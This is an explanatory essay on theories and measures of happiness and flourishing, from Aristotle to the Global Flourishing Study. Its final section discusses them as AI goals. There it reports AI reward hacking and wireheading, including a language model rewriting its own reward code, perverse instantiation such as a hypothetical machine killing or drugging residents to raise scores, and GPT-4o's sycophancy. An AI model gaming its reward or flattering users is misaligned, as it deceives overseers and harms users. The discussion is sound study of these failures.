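Someone who wanted to improve people's feelings would therefore focus much more on loneliness than on university degrees. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because the questions about headaches and being alone, like those about feelings, referred to the previous day.

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no income at which well-being levelled off. He prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones at random moments and collected 1,725,994 answers to the question "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale. Each doubling of income went with about the same improvement in how people felt. The slope against the logarithm of income was 0.109 up to $80,000 and 0.110 above it. He suggested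 that the yes-or-no questions used in earlier research had hidden the improvement, since most people on high incomes were already giving the best possible answer.

Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the phone data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator, and found a plateau only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers 2023, *Income and emotional well-being*). At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope fell from 1.90 below $100,000 to a statistically insignificant 0.34 above it. The slope hardly changed at the 30th percentile and became steeper at the 85th. They suggest that money relieves some kinds of misery but not others, such as bereavement or clinical depression. They compare the 2010 questions to a dementia test, which can identify people who are struggling but can't rank everyone else.

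These findings are all associations, so they don't show how much happier a pay rise would make anyone. The associations are also weak, with median happiness only about five points out of 100 higher at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000. In Killingsworth's 2021 study, income correlated at 0.17 with life satisfaction and 0.09 with momentary feelings, so it accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in satisfaction and less than 1 per cent in feelings. The link between income and happiness still depends on which sense of "happiness" is measured, but less than the 2010 study suggested.

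Later work hasn't settled how income relates to happiness. In *Money and Happiness* (2024), Killingsworth compared 33,269 people of varied incomes with two groups of wealthy people, of 49 and 2,129, and found that the wealthy were considerably happier. But CBS News reports that the surveys asked how satisfied people were with their lives, so the result doesn't show that millionaires feel better from moment to moment. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites studies of American time-use records and a German panel survey that found no relationship between income and daily happiness.

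There is a similar dispute about whether people in richer countries feel better or are only more satisfied with their lives. In one analysis of Gallup's world survey, national income had a correlation of 0.78 with life satisfaction but only 0.29 with positive feelings and −0.04 with negative ones. In *Economic development and emotional well-being*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling (2026) suspected that the correlations with feelings were weak partly because Gallup asked yes-or-no questions. They used European surveys of 177,948 people in 33 countries, taken between 2006 and 2023. These surveys asked how often in the past week people had felt happy, enjoyed life, or felt sad or depressed, and offered four possible answers. National income was associated with these feelings as well as with life satisfaction.

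None of these surveys fully measures happiness as Haybron understands it, because they lack questions about how easily people become upset or whether they find it hard to relax. Mental health questionnaires often include such questions. Haybron admits that adding them to large surveys might not change the results much, since people who are prone to sadness also tend to feel sad more often.

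## Flourishing as an objective good

Aristotle's test identifies flourishing as the highest good but does not specify what flourishing is. He looks for the answer in what human beings characteristically do.

### The function argument

The Greek word *ergon* means "work" or "task", and translators usually render it as "function". The argument in I.7, following the translation in *Book 1*, goes roughly like this:

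1. If a thing has a function, its good lies in performing that function well. This holds for flute-players, sculptors and other craftsmen.
2. Human beings have a function. It would be odd if carpenters and shoemakers had one, and eyes, hands and feet too, but a human being did not.
3. The human function is not growth, which plants share, or perception, which horses and oxen share. What remains is a life of action that involves reason.
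4. An excellent thing of a given kind has the same function as any other thing of that kind, but performs it well. A lyre-player plays the lyre, and an excellent lyre-player plays it well.
5. To perform a function well is to perform it with the virtue that belongs to it.
6. So the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, or with the best and most complete virtue if there are several.

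Aristotle adds that this must go on for a complete life, since one swallow does not make a spring.

"Virtue" here means excellence of any kind, and the six steps don't mention justice or courage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* reports a common complaint that the argument is too general to show that anyone is better off for having these particular virtues. Aristotle calls his conclusion an outline and fills it in later, for readers he expects to have been well brought up. Even the outline implies that a person who had every virtue but slept through life would not flourish, because flourishing consists in doing something. Tomas, who has learned and created little, does poorly by this standard, while Ruth, with her clinic and her brother, does well.

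### Whether human beings have a function

A carpenter has a function because people want things built, and an eye has one because of what it does for the animal. Neither explanation applies to a human being, who is neither a tradesman by birth nor an organ. The whole person also need not have a function just because each part of the body has one.

Korsgaard (2008), in *Aristotle's Function Argument*, replies that a function need not be a purpose. She takes it to be how a thing does what it does. Her example in *The Human Good* is a radio. Its purposes include broadcasting music and giving early warnings, but its function is roughly to transmit electromagnetic waves and make them audible. Nobody made living things to serve a purpose, but they still work in a certain way. An organism maintains its own form by using nutrition to replace what constantly wears out. Human beings live by making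 rational choices, and on Korsgaard's reading this is their function.

Korsgaard's reading makes the second step much easier to accept and helps with the third. Aristotle seems to be looking for whatever only humans do, which is a poor guide to how to live. The British philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out that humans are also unusual in despoiling their environment and killing things for fun. Aristotle doesn't even think reason is unique to humans, since he believes god thinks without ceasing. For Korsgaard, reason matters because it changes how people do everything, including eating and raising children, which other animals also do. But a careful burglar makes rational choices too, so to exclude him one must show that choosing well means more than choosing efficiently.

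Scholars have nearly always assumed that a function (*ergon*) is an activity. *The Concept of Ergon* (Baker, 2015) argues that this is true of the eye, whose *ergon* is seeing, but not of the sculptor, whose *ergon* is a sculpture. Elsewhere Aristotle gives a shoe as the shoemaker's *ergon* and a house as the builder's. Baker's version of the function argument starts from the premise that the human good is the best thing a human being can achieve. The best thing a sculptor achieves is an excellent sculpture, and by the same reasoning the best thing a human being achieves is excellent living. This explains why Aristotle thought a thing's function bears on its *highest* good, since sculpting well is presumably not the best thing a sculptor can achieve.

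### Whether being a good human is good for the human

Peter Glassen objected in 1957 that even if human beings have a function, Aristotle confuses being a good human being with what is good for a human being. Lee's *The Function Argument in the Eudemian Ethics* illustrates the objection with a species of spider in which the female eats the male after mating. A male that courts and mates successfully is an excellent specimen, but staying away might have been better for him. Baker's reading doesn't remove the problem, because a sculptor's best achievement may be a masterpiece that ruins her health.

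Korsgaard defines something as good for a thing if it tends to maintain or promote that thing's ability to function. This explains why food and sleep are good for people, but it treats functioning as the standard, so it doesn't answer the critic who asks why functioning well should itself benefit anyone. Kathleen Wilkes gave an influential answer that relies on practical wisdom and the other virtues. Lee objects that Aristotle hasn't yet introduced these virtues in I.7.

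Lee thinks Aristotle avoided the problem in his other ethical treatise, the *Eudemian Ethics*. There Aristotle starts with all the goods that people can achieve and repeatedly divides them, keeping the better part each time. Goods in the soul are better than goods outside it. Exercising a state is better than merely having it, and virtue is the best state, so the best activity is the exercise of virtue. Complete virtue and a complete life are better than incomplete ones. So the highest good is the activity of a complete life in accordance with complete virtue. Aristotle asks what is best for human beings and never infers it from what makes someone a good specimen.

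A hedonist can accept much of this. Aristotle supports the first division by observing that everyone takes the end to be wisdom, virtue or pleasure, and the hedonist takes it to be pleasure. She can also agree that enjoying oneself is better than merely being able to. But she will reject his claim that the best activity is the exercise of the best state, because she thinks an activity is good only if it is pleasant. The *Eudemian* argument therefore avoids Glassen's objection by relying on principles about value that a hedonist has no reason to accept.

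### Pleasure in the activity

Aristotle thinks people can flourish without giving up pleasure. Some of Plato's associates had argued that pleasure can't be the good because it is a process of restoration, like refilling an empty stomach, and a process is worth less than its goal. In *Book 7* Aristotle answers that such restoration is only incidentally pleasant. People who are recovering enjoy sharp and bitter things they wouldn't otherwise like, and contemplation is pleasant without any earlier lack. He instead defines pleasure as the unimpeded activity of a natural state, such as a healthy eye seeing clearly. In the next chapter, translated in *Book 7.5*, he allows that some kind of pleasure may be the supreme good.

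Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* separates pleasure slightly from activity. Building a temple is incomplete until the temple stands, whereas seeing is complete at every moment, and so is enjoyment. Aristotle adds that a person can *become* pleased quickly but can't *be* pleased quickly, in the way one can walk quickly. Pleasure completes an activity "as an end which supervenes", like the bloom of youth on people in their prime. The comparison is obscure, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Aristotle probably means that the activity is already perfect and the pleasure is a bonus. He also says that nobody enjoys anything continuously because people get tired and their activity slackens.

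Aristotle argues that each activity has its own pleasure, which improves it. People who enjoy geometry, for example, become better at it. A pleasure that belongs to another activity gets in the way, so lovers of the flute can't follow an argument when they overhear someone playing, and theatregoers eat the most sweets when the actors are bad. He concludes that a pleasure is good or bad depending on whether its activity is. He also thinks nobody would choose to keep a child's mind for life, however much they enjoyed what children enjoy.

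Bentham, by contrast, treats pleasure as a product that many activities yield, as different power stations yield electricity. If he is right, it makes sense to ask whether Ines could get her 90 units more easily from something other than cooking. For Aristotle, only people who cook well can have the pleasure of cooking well, and only just people can have the pleasure of justice. On his view, a machine could not give its users these pleasures without the activities, though it might give them some other pleasure, such as that of having vivid sensations.

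This account fits Ines's absorption in her work better than it fits a good mood that has no object. The patients with electrodes in their brains are also a problem for it, since at least one reported pleasure while doing nothing but pressing a button. An Aristotelian could say that the current set off some activity of the senses, but if any stimulation counts as activity, the claim that pleasure accompanies activity hardly matters.

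Aristotle's theory gives a general reason for denying that a torturer's delight is good. But he also suggests that disgraceful pleasures are pleasures only to people with corrupted tastes, and that what seems pleasant to a good person really is pleasant. It is hard to believe that the torturer isn't enjoying himself. Aristotle only needs to claim that the enjoyment is worthless, which is easier to defend.

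### Modern versions

Few philosophers now accept Aristotle's biology or his view of god, but many still look for an objective account of the human good. They disagree most about what makes something a good.

Philippa Foot and Rosalind Hursthouse tie flourishing to the way of life of the species. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot argues that we judge living things by how their kind lives. Deer escape predators by running, so a slow deer is defective. Human beings need justice and courage in a similar way, because they depend on agreements and on one another, though their ends go beyond survival and reproduction. One objection concerns a deer whose unusual colouring lets it escape by camouflage. It survives as well as any other deer, but its colouring isn't a natural excellence in Foot's sense because deer don't characteristically live that way. The same reasoning could count against a hermit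 or a monk who lives well in an uncommon way.

Richard Kraut's developmentalism, set out in *What Is Good and Why* (2007), holds that flourishing is the maturing and exercise of a living thing's powers. On this view, it is good for a plant to put down roots and for a child to learn to talk. Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) starts instead from human nature, which he identifies with the properties that are essential to human beings and that they have only because they are living things. The second condition excludes occupying space, which is essential to people but also to stones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* groups Hurka with Foot as philosophers who derive the human good from human nature.

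Martha Nussbaum argues that a just society owes its members a set of capabilities, or real opportunities, up to a decent minimum. A person who fasts and a person who starves are equally hungry, but only the first has the opportunity to eat. Nussbaum wants governments to secure the opportunity and leave people to decide whether to use it, so her list isn't meant as a full account of how well a life goes.

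Derek Parfit and John Finnis list goods without deriving them from human nature. Finnis, a legal philosopher, thinks that each of his basic goods is self-evidently worth pursuing and that careful reflection will confirm this.

| | What goes into the specification | Place of pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Foot and Hursthouse | Traits that suit a human way of life. Hursthouse judges them by four ends: survival, the continuance of the species, characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain, and the good of the group | One of Hursthouse's four ends |
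| Kraut | Exercise of physical, sensory, emotional, intellectual and social powers | The exercise must be enjoyable |
| Hurka | Physical health, knowledge, and the forming and achieving of complex aims | Not a perfection in itself |
| Nussbaum | Ten capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, affiliation, play and control over one's environment | The opportunity for it belongs on the list |
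| Parfit | Examples such as knowledge, rational activity, being a good parent and awareness of true beauty | May be needed for the other goods to count |
| Finnis | Life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion | Not a basic good |

### A good that leaves its owner cold

A chess champion whose parents pushed her into the game might play brilliantly and understand positions that baffle other grandmasters, yet never have cared about chess. Many people doubt that her achievement does *her* any good. Peter Railton wrote in 1986 that what is good for a person must be something she would find to some degree compelling or attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. He thought that denying this would mean accepting "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Philosophers call this requirement the resonance constraint.

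If the constraint requires only that the champion *would* care under ideal conditions, a defender of flourishing can say that she would, once she had recovered from her upbringing. If it requires that she care now, it also causes trouble for hedonism, because on a felt-quality theory a person could be indifferent to a pleasant feeling that is good for her. Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, argues that every theory must allow people to be alienated from their own well-being, and that sophisticated objectivists can use a resonance constraint against their opponents.

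Caring about something also doesn't seem to be enough to make it good for us. *The Elements of Well-Being* cites philosophers' imagined examples of people who want a saucer of mud for its own sake, or who want to count the blades of grass along a street. Getting what they want doesn't seem to benefit them.

One way to respect both intuitions is to say that a life goes well when a person enjoys, or otherwise warms to, things worth having. Parfit found a view of this kind attractive, and Kraut's insistence on enjoyment has the same effect. On this view, the champion gains nothing from her chess, and the grass-counter gains little from his counting. But the view also has the awkward implication that a woman whose depression stops her feeling anything for her children does not benefit from their love while the illness lasts. Some will think this is what is so terrible about depression. Others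 will say that their love is still good for her, and that her illness prevents her from feeling it. They can keep the weaker constraint, which requires only that she would respond if she were well.

### What unites the list, and what weighs it

Hedonists often complain that a list of goods is arbitrary. If friendship and knowledge are both good for people, there should be a reason why they are on the list and tidiness isn't. Crisp distinguishes enumerative theories, which list the things that are good for people, from explanatory theories, which explain why they are good. Hedonism also has a list, with pleasure as its only item, so a hedonist who is asked why pleasure is good has to give an explanation or stop there, as Finnis does with his seven goods.

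Perfectionists do offer an explanation, which is that each item develops human nature. Gilabert observes in *Perfectionism and Dignity* that the success of traditional perfectionism then depends on its account of human nature and of how that nature is connected to well-being. It is hard to define human nature in a way that includes friendship but excludes aggression. Hurka's definition is more careful than most, but Glassen can still ask why developing a person's essential properties should be good for that person.

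The lack of weights is a more serious problem for anyone who wants a specification. Suppose someone scores the three invented lives out of 10 on each of three goods.

| | Pleasure | Achievement | Relationships | Equal weights | Pleasure counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 8 | 7 | 4 | 19 | 27 |
| Tomas | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 14 |
| Ruth | 4 | 8 | 8 | 20 | 24 |

Ruth has the best life if the goods count equally, but Ines does if pleasure counts double. If pleasure has weight *k* and the other two goods have weight 1, Ines scores 8*k* + 11 and Ruth 4*k* + 16, so Ines scores higher when *k* exceeds 1.25. Neither Parfit's list nor Finnis's determines *k*.

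Finnis accepts this. He thinks the basic goods are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common measure for trading one for another. A list without weights can still rank some lives. Ines does better than Tomas on all three goods, so she has the better life whatever the weights. Nussbaum's minimum also gives a partial ranking. If the minimum is 4 on each good, Tomas falls below it on two while Ines and Ruth pass, but the theory doesn't rank Ines against Ruth. Aristotle would leave such comparisons to a person of practical wisdom, judging case by case. Sensible people may well decide this way, but two of them could rank Ines and Ruth differently, and neither could show the other that she was wrong.

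### Elitism and the thriving scoundrel

If flourishing consists in developing one's powers, gifted people who attend good schools seem likely to flourish more than others. Aristotle wrote for upper-class men and, as Gottlieb notes, denigrated women, slaves and artisans, but she thinks his general theory applies to everyone. A modern perfectionist who gave most weight to the greatest achievements might still want to spend public money on a few geniuses.

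Hurka (2021), in *Perfectionism*, grants that some versions of the view have been hostile to equality or liberty, but replies that others have favoured both. Whether a version favours them depends largely on which states it counts as good. If autonomy is one of them, for example, perfectionists have a reason to protect individual freedom. Nussbaum's minimum also works against elitism, because it directs help first to people who fall below it. But neither reply changes the ranking of lives. A person with a severe intellectual disability who is affectionate and happy will still do badly on Hurka's measures of knowledge and complex aims, and many people who know someone like that will think the measures are wrong. Kraut's list, which includes emotional, sensory and social powers, rates such a person's life higher and is probably more accurate.

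The scoundrel presents the opposite difficulty. He is a healthy, clever swindler whose many friends never find him out, and he dies peacefully at ninety. Williams wrote that some such people flourish by the standard of "the bright eye and the gleaming coat". If flourishing requires moral virtue, a defender of that view has to explain what the swindler is missing, and if it doesn't, a person can live well without being good, contrary to Aristotle.

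Hursthouse compares virtue to following a doctor's advice. Giving up smoking doesn't guarantee a long life, and some smokers live to ninety, but it is still the best bet for anyone who wants one. This is a reasonable answer to whether one should be honest, but it means accepting that the swindler did well. Foot claims more boldly that happiness in its deepest sense involves goodness, so someone who enjoys doing wrong isn't happy in that sense. Her claim will probably convince people who already admire honesty, but not the swindler. Hurka denies that developing one's nature always involves treating others morally, so the swindler may achieve much perfection and still deserve condemnation. Hurka's answer requires the least special pleading, and it fits the common thought that bad people sometimes have good lives. A defender of friendship as a basic good can add that the swindler's life has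 a real defect, since his friends are attached to the person he pretends to be.

### Putting flourishing on a scale

In the 1980s Carol Ryff, an American psychologist, became dissatisfied with surveys that measured only happiness and life satisfaction. Her scales, published in 1989, cover self-acceptance, positive relations with others, autonomy, environmental mastery (roughly, managing one's everyday affairs), purpose in life and personal growth. People rate how strongly they agree with statements about themselves. The original version had 20 statements for each of these six areas, and the shortest common version has three per area.

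Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard, proposed a simpler index in 2017. People answer two questions, on a scale from 0 to 10, about each of five subjects: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, and close relationships. A longer form adds financial security. The score is an average, so every subject has equal weight, whereas Parfit and Finnis didn't specify any weights. Someone who scores 10 on four subjects and 0 on relationships gets 8, and ranks above someone who scores 7.5 on all five. Aristotle would have ranked them the other way round, because he thought nobody would choose to live without friends.

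VanderWeele, Byron Johnson and many colleagues used these questions in the Global Flourishing Study, for which Gallup is interviewing the same people over several years. The first results, published in 2025, came from 202,898 people in 22 countries and territories. Average scores ranged from about 8 in Indonesia to a little under 6 in Japan. Several middle-income countries did better than richer ones on meaning and relationships but worse on financial security. Overall, scores were roughly flat from 18 to the late forties and then rose, so young adults did worse than earlier research suggested they would. The pattern varied, and in Poland and Tanzania older people scored lower. Married people and those who attended religious services weekly reported higher scores on average. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, a paper on AI that uses the same idea of flourishing,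 single out the findings on social connectedness and childhood experiences as ones that recur across countries.

The sample is very large, but these first results come from a single round of interviews. People described their childhoods from memory, and those who are doing well now may remember their parents more fondly. Countries may also differ in how readily people give themselves an 8, a problem that affects life-satisfaction surveys too. One measure of character is people's own rating of how far they always act to promote good, even in difficult situations, so the swindler might get the top score on it.

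### When the two scores nearly coincide

Psychologists call pleasant feelings and satisfaction "hedonic" well-being, and call what Ryff measures "eudaimonic". In 2002 Corey Keyes, Dov Shmotkin and Ryff analysed a survey of 3,032 Americans and concluded that the two were related but distinct. David Disabato and colleagues reached a different conclusion in their 2016 paper *Different Types of Well-Being?*, which used data from 7,617 people in 109 countries. After allowing for measurement error, they estimated the correlation between the two at 0.96. In 2018 Fallon Goodman and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.98 between subjective well-being and another popular measure of flourishing, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment.

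Statistical choices affect these figures. Mohsen Joshanloo found the two kinds of well-being easier to separate with a method that lets a single question count towards both. But when scores overlap this much, apparent differences between them are unreliable. In 2013 Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues reported that hedonic and eudaimonic well-being were associated with opposite patterns of gene activity in 80 adults, although the two scores correlated at 0.79. Nicholas Brown and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that dividing the 14 survey questions into two arbitrary groups often gave equally statistically significant results.

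Even with a correlation of 0.96, if both scores follow bell curves, they will rank two randomly chosen people in opposite orders about 9 per cent of the time (½ − arcsin(0.96)/π). A government could therefore use either questionnaire to find out which regions were doing badly and seldom go wrong, but a person choosing between Ines's life and Ruth's might be looking at one of the exceptions. In 2013, Roy Baumeister and colleagues found some of these exceptions in a survey of 397 American adults. People who reported more worry and stress tended to be less happy but to find their lives more meaningful, a pattern that seems to fit Ruth.

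Hedonists may take the close correlation as support for their view, but pluralists also expect people to enjoy what they think worthwhile, so it doesn't support one view over the other.

These questionnaires may not even measure flourishing, which is a greater worry for its defenders. Ryff and VanderWeele ask people how they see their own relationships, purpose and character, and a person in a good mood is likely to see all of them favourably. Kagan's deceived businessman would score as highly as a man whose family loved him. A researcher would have to ask other people, such as his wife, to find out how good his relationships really were.

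## Happiness and flourishing as goals for AI systems

Happiness surveys can help a government find regions that are doing badly, but if officials' pay depended on the answers, some would find it easier to coach respondents than to improve their lives. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

An optimiser is a system that searches through possible actions for the one that best achieves a stated goal. If a hospital manager tells a nurse to make the patients smile, she won't paralyse their faces, because she knows what the manager wants and cares about the patients. An optimiser given the same instruction could choose paralysis unless something in its goal counts against it. The more actions it can consider, the more likely one of them will score well for a reason nobody intended. A person can live by the idea that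 pleasure is the good without deciding exactly what pleasure is or how to add it up, but anyone who gives that idea to a powerful optimiser has to decide both.

### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's replies

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed giving intelligent machines an innate love of human beings. Engineers would first build simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines had learned into more powerful machines as basic values, with human happiness as a reward and unhappiness as a punishment.

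Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that a superintelligence with values learned from smiling people might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human being, and that such pictures would not fool it.

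Yudkowsky answered in a 2008 essay, *Magical Categories*, that the machine could distinguish a molecular picture from a happy person and still pursue the pictures, if its learned rule for what to value covered both. The training examples would contain no molecular pictures, so they couldn't settle whether the rule covered such pictures. He compared this with a possibly apocryphal story about researchers who trained a program to spot tanks in photographs. All the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days, and the program learned to recognise cloudy days instead.

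Hibbard was right that better recognisers would prevent the crudest mistakes. But even a perfect recogniser of happy faces and voices would not detect happiness itself, and a powerful machine might find ways to produce the faces and voices without it. A machine that could detect happiness directly might still produce it with a drug, and in his proposal Hibbard doesn't say whether that would be a failure.

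### Perverse instantiation and hedonium

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases like these, in which a machine satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. In his examples, a machine with the goal of making us smile might paralyse our facial muscles into constant beaming smiles. If its programmers forbade it to touch the muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they changed the goal to making us happy, it might implant electrodes in our brains' pleasure centres.

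Bostrom also discussed hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. A machine whose goal was to maximise pleasure might convert planets into it. Rather like Plato's oyster, hedonium could lack memory, language and anything else that pleasure doesn't require.

This example shows how the choice of goal changes the result. Suppose a machine runs a town of 1,000 people. Cameras check every face once a minute for 16 waking hours, so they can record at most 960 smiles per person each day. Phones ask people to rate how they feel right now from 0 to 10. Suppose the machine can also measure how people really feel, from −10 to 10. It is considering four actions, and the highest score for each goal is in bold.

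| Action | Smiles per person per day | Average momentary rating | Average happiness | Total happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open clinics and shorten the working week | 30 | 7 | 4 | **4,000** |
| Fix everyone's face in a smile | **960** | 1 | −6 | −6,000 |
| Pay people for high ratings | 25 | **10** | 3 | 3,000 |
| Painlessly kill all but the 100 happiest, and drug the survivors so that they don't grieve | 40 | 9 | **8** | 800 |

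Each goal selects a different action. Total happiness selects the clinics, but only because the list is short. If a fifth action were to replace the town with a million minds made of hedonium, each with a happiness of 10, the total would be 10 million, and this goal would select that action instead. Hedonium would also give the highest average, though a machine maximizing only the average could stop after making one such mind.

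The programmers might respond by counting only the 1,000 residents and scoring anyone who dies at zero. Average and total happiness then always rank outcomes the same way, and neither killing people nor making hedonium raises the score. The highest-scoring action is to give every resident electrodes that keep them at 10, for a total of 10,000.

### Goals that hedonists would endorse

Some of these outcomes come from stating hedonism badly, and others are what certain hedonists should want.

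| Outcome | Choice that leads to it | Who could endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| Forced smiles or pictures of faces | Using expressions as a proxy for pleasure | No hedonist |
| Paying for high ratings | Using people's reports as a proxy for pleasure | No hedonist, if the clinics would make people feel better |
| Electrodes that cause craving without enjoyment | Treating the urge for more as pleasure | Only a hedonist who thinks that urge is what makes an experience a pleasure |
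| Electrodes that cause lasting bliss | Treating pleasure as a feeling that needs no particular activity | A hedonist who accepts that account, if nothing more pleasant is available |
| Killing the less happy | Ranking outcomes by average happiness | A hedonist who ranks outcomes that way |
| Hedonium | Ranking outcomes by total pleasure, whoever or whatever feels it | A hedonist about impersonal value who adds up pleasure |

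Better measurement would prevent the forced smiles and the bought ratings but not hedonium, because a machine that made hedonium would have correctly carried out the goal of maximizing pleasure. Anyone horrified by that result has a reason to doubt hedonism, as do people who refuse Nozick's experience machine. Yudkowsky suggested in *Value Is Fragile* (2009) that boredom is part of what hedonism leaves out. A machine designed to promote everything people value except variety might find the single best experience and repeat it forever.

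Hedonism about well-being, unlike hedonism about impersonal value, doesn't imply that anyone should create more lives. A hedonist about well-being can also object that killing the 900 residents is bad for them because it deprives them of future pleasure, but she has no similar objection to the blissful electrodes.

Even someone who wants to maximize total pleasure should hesitate before making hedonium. Nobody knows which physical processes produce pleasure, so a machine working from a mistaken theory might fill the universe with matter that feels nothing. Bostrom also considered a compromise for the case in which hedonium really would be best. Humans could keep a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, and let the rest of the accessible universe become hedonium. A hedonist would lose very little under this compromise, but programmers would have to give the machine a second goal that hedonism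 doesn't justify.

### Wireheading

The word "wirehead" comes from science fiction, where it means a person addicted to electrical stimulation of the brain, like the rats that pressed a lever for current. In AI research, wireheading means that a machine interferes with the process that produces its reward signal, so that the signal stays high whatever happens in the world. The machine in charge of the town would be wireheading if it wrote a row of 10s into the ratings database, but not if it paid residents for high ratings, because the residents would really have sent those ratings.

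In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained a program to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, which awards points for hitting targets along the course and not for finishing. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets as they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but scored about 20 per cent higher than human players on average. The program earned its points within the rules of the game, so the fault lay in the goal. By contrast, a language model in a 2024 study by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic rewrote the code that calculated its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. The researchers had given it access to the code after training it on milder ways of gaming its goals.

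The two problems need different remedies. In *Model-Based Utility Functions* (2012), Hibbard proposed that a machine should first infer the state of the world and then score that state, rather than its sensor readings. A machine that scored the residents' happiness in this way would gain nothing by faking the ratings, since its model of the world would show that nobody was any happier. But it would still implant the electrodes if that outcome scored best under its definition of happiness.

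A hedonist would also see a difference in value between a person with electrodes in her brain and a machine with a very high reward signal. The person may be getting something good, if what she feels is pleasure, but the machine's reward is only a large number unless the machine feels something too.

### Training on approval

Developers train chatbots on people's approval. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict which they will prefer. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with the second model. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that people often prefer things that are not good for them. They may prefer flattery over truth, or a quick answer over an understanding of the subject.

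OpenAI had this problem after it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The update made the chatbot strikingly sycophantic. It flattered users and, as OpenAI later acknowledged, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each of several changes had looked helpful on its own, but together they seemed to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model did well in the company's tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

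Because OpenAI changed several things at once, we can't tell from the episode how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up reward. It does show that the measures the company relied on could all look good while the product was getting worse. A thumbs-up records what someone thinks of one answer just after reading it. A user might give one to an answer that praises their bad business plan, even if the plan later ruins them. A hedonist can explain the mistake as well as anyone, since the flattery gave a little pleasure at once and risked much more pain later.

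Researchers are beginning to measure chatbots' later effects on users. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes a trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, who assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. People with the more sycophantic chatbots ended up less satisfied with face-to-face company and were more likely to return to the chatbot. A developer who judged success by how often users returned would have preferred the version that did more harm. The trial mainly compared sycophantic chatbots with neutral ones, so it is weaker evidence about whether people would be better off with no chatbot.

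### What the companies now ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behavior, instructs models not to be sycophantic. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, an update in December 2025 also directed models to "love humanity".

In the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend who is good for them, not out of compulsion. Anthropic considers flattery and encouraging isolation harmful, but it also considers paternalism and moralising disrespectful. It accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but if she has said that she wants to improve her skills, Claude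 should take that into account.

In this document, Anthropic lists considerations and leaves Claude to weigh them case by case, as Aristotle left such decisions to a person of practical wisdom. This avoids a simple target like the one the machine in the town exploited. But it makes success harder to check, because two people could read the same conversation and disagree about whether Claude had supported the user's flourishing. Laukkonen and colleagues think later versions of such documents should specify which dimensions of well-being a model supports, which traditions shape its idea of a meaningful life, and how it balances conflicting conceptions.

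### Scoring answers for flourishing

One attempt to turn flourishing into a score is Gloo's Flourishing AI Benchmark, described in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025). Gloo, a company in Boulder, Colorado, makes data and AI tools for faith-based and mission-driven organisations, according to Axios' *Boulder-based Gloo evaluates AI on faith values* (2026). Six of the benchmark's seven dimensions come from the longer form of VanderWeele's questionnaire, and the seventh is faith and spirituality.

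The original version contained 1,229 questions. More than three quarters were multiple-choice or otherwise had a correct answer, and the rest asked for advice in realistic situations. AI models playing the part of experts scored the advice. A model received three scores for each dimension:

- The percentage of factual questions it answered correctly.
- The average score for its advice on questions about that dimension.
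- The average score for its advice on other questions, where the judge thought the dimension was relevant. An answer about retirement savings that mentions talking to one's family, for example, may also count towards relationships.

The score for each dimension is the geometric mean of these three numbers, which is the cube root of their product. OpenAI's o3 model scored 74, 43 and 25 for faith, so its faith score was ∛(74 × 43 × 25), or about 43. The overall score is the geometric mean of all seven dimensions, so a high score in one dimension makes up less for a low score in another than it would in an ordinary average. A 0 in any dimension makes the overall score 0, while someone who scores 0 for relationships can still get a high score on VanderWeele's ordinary average.

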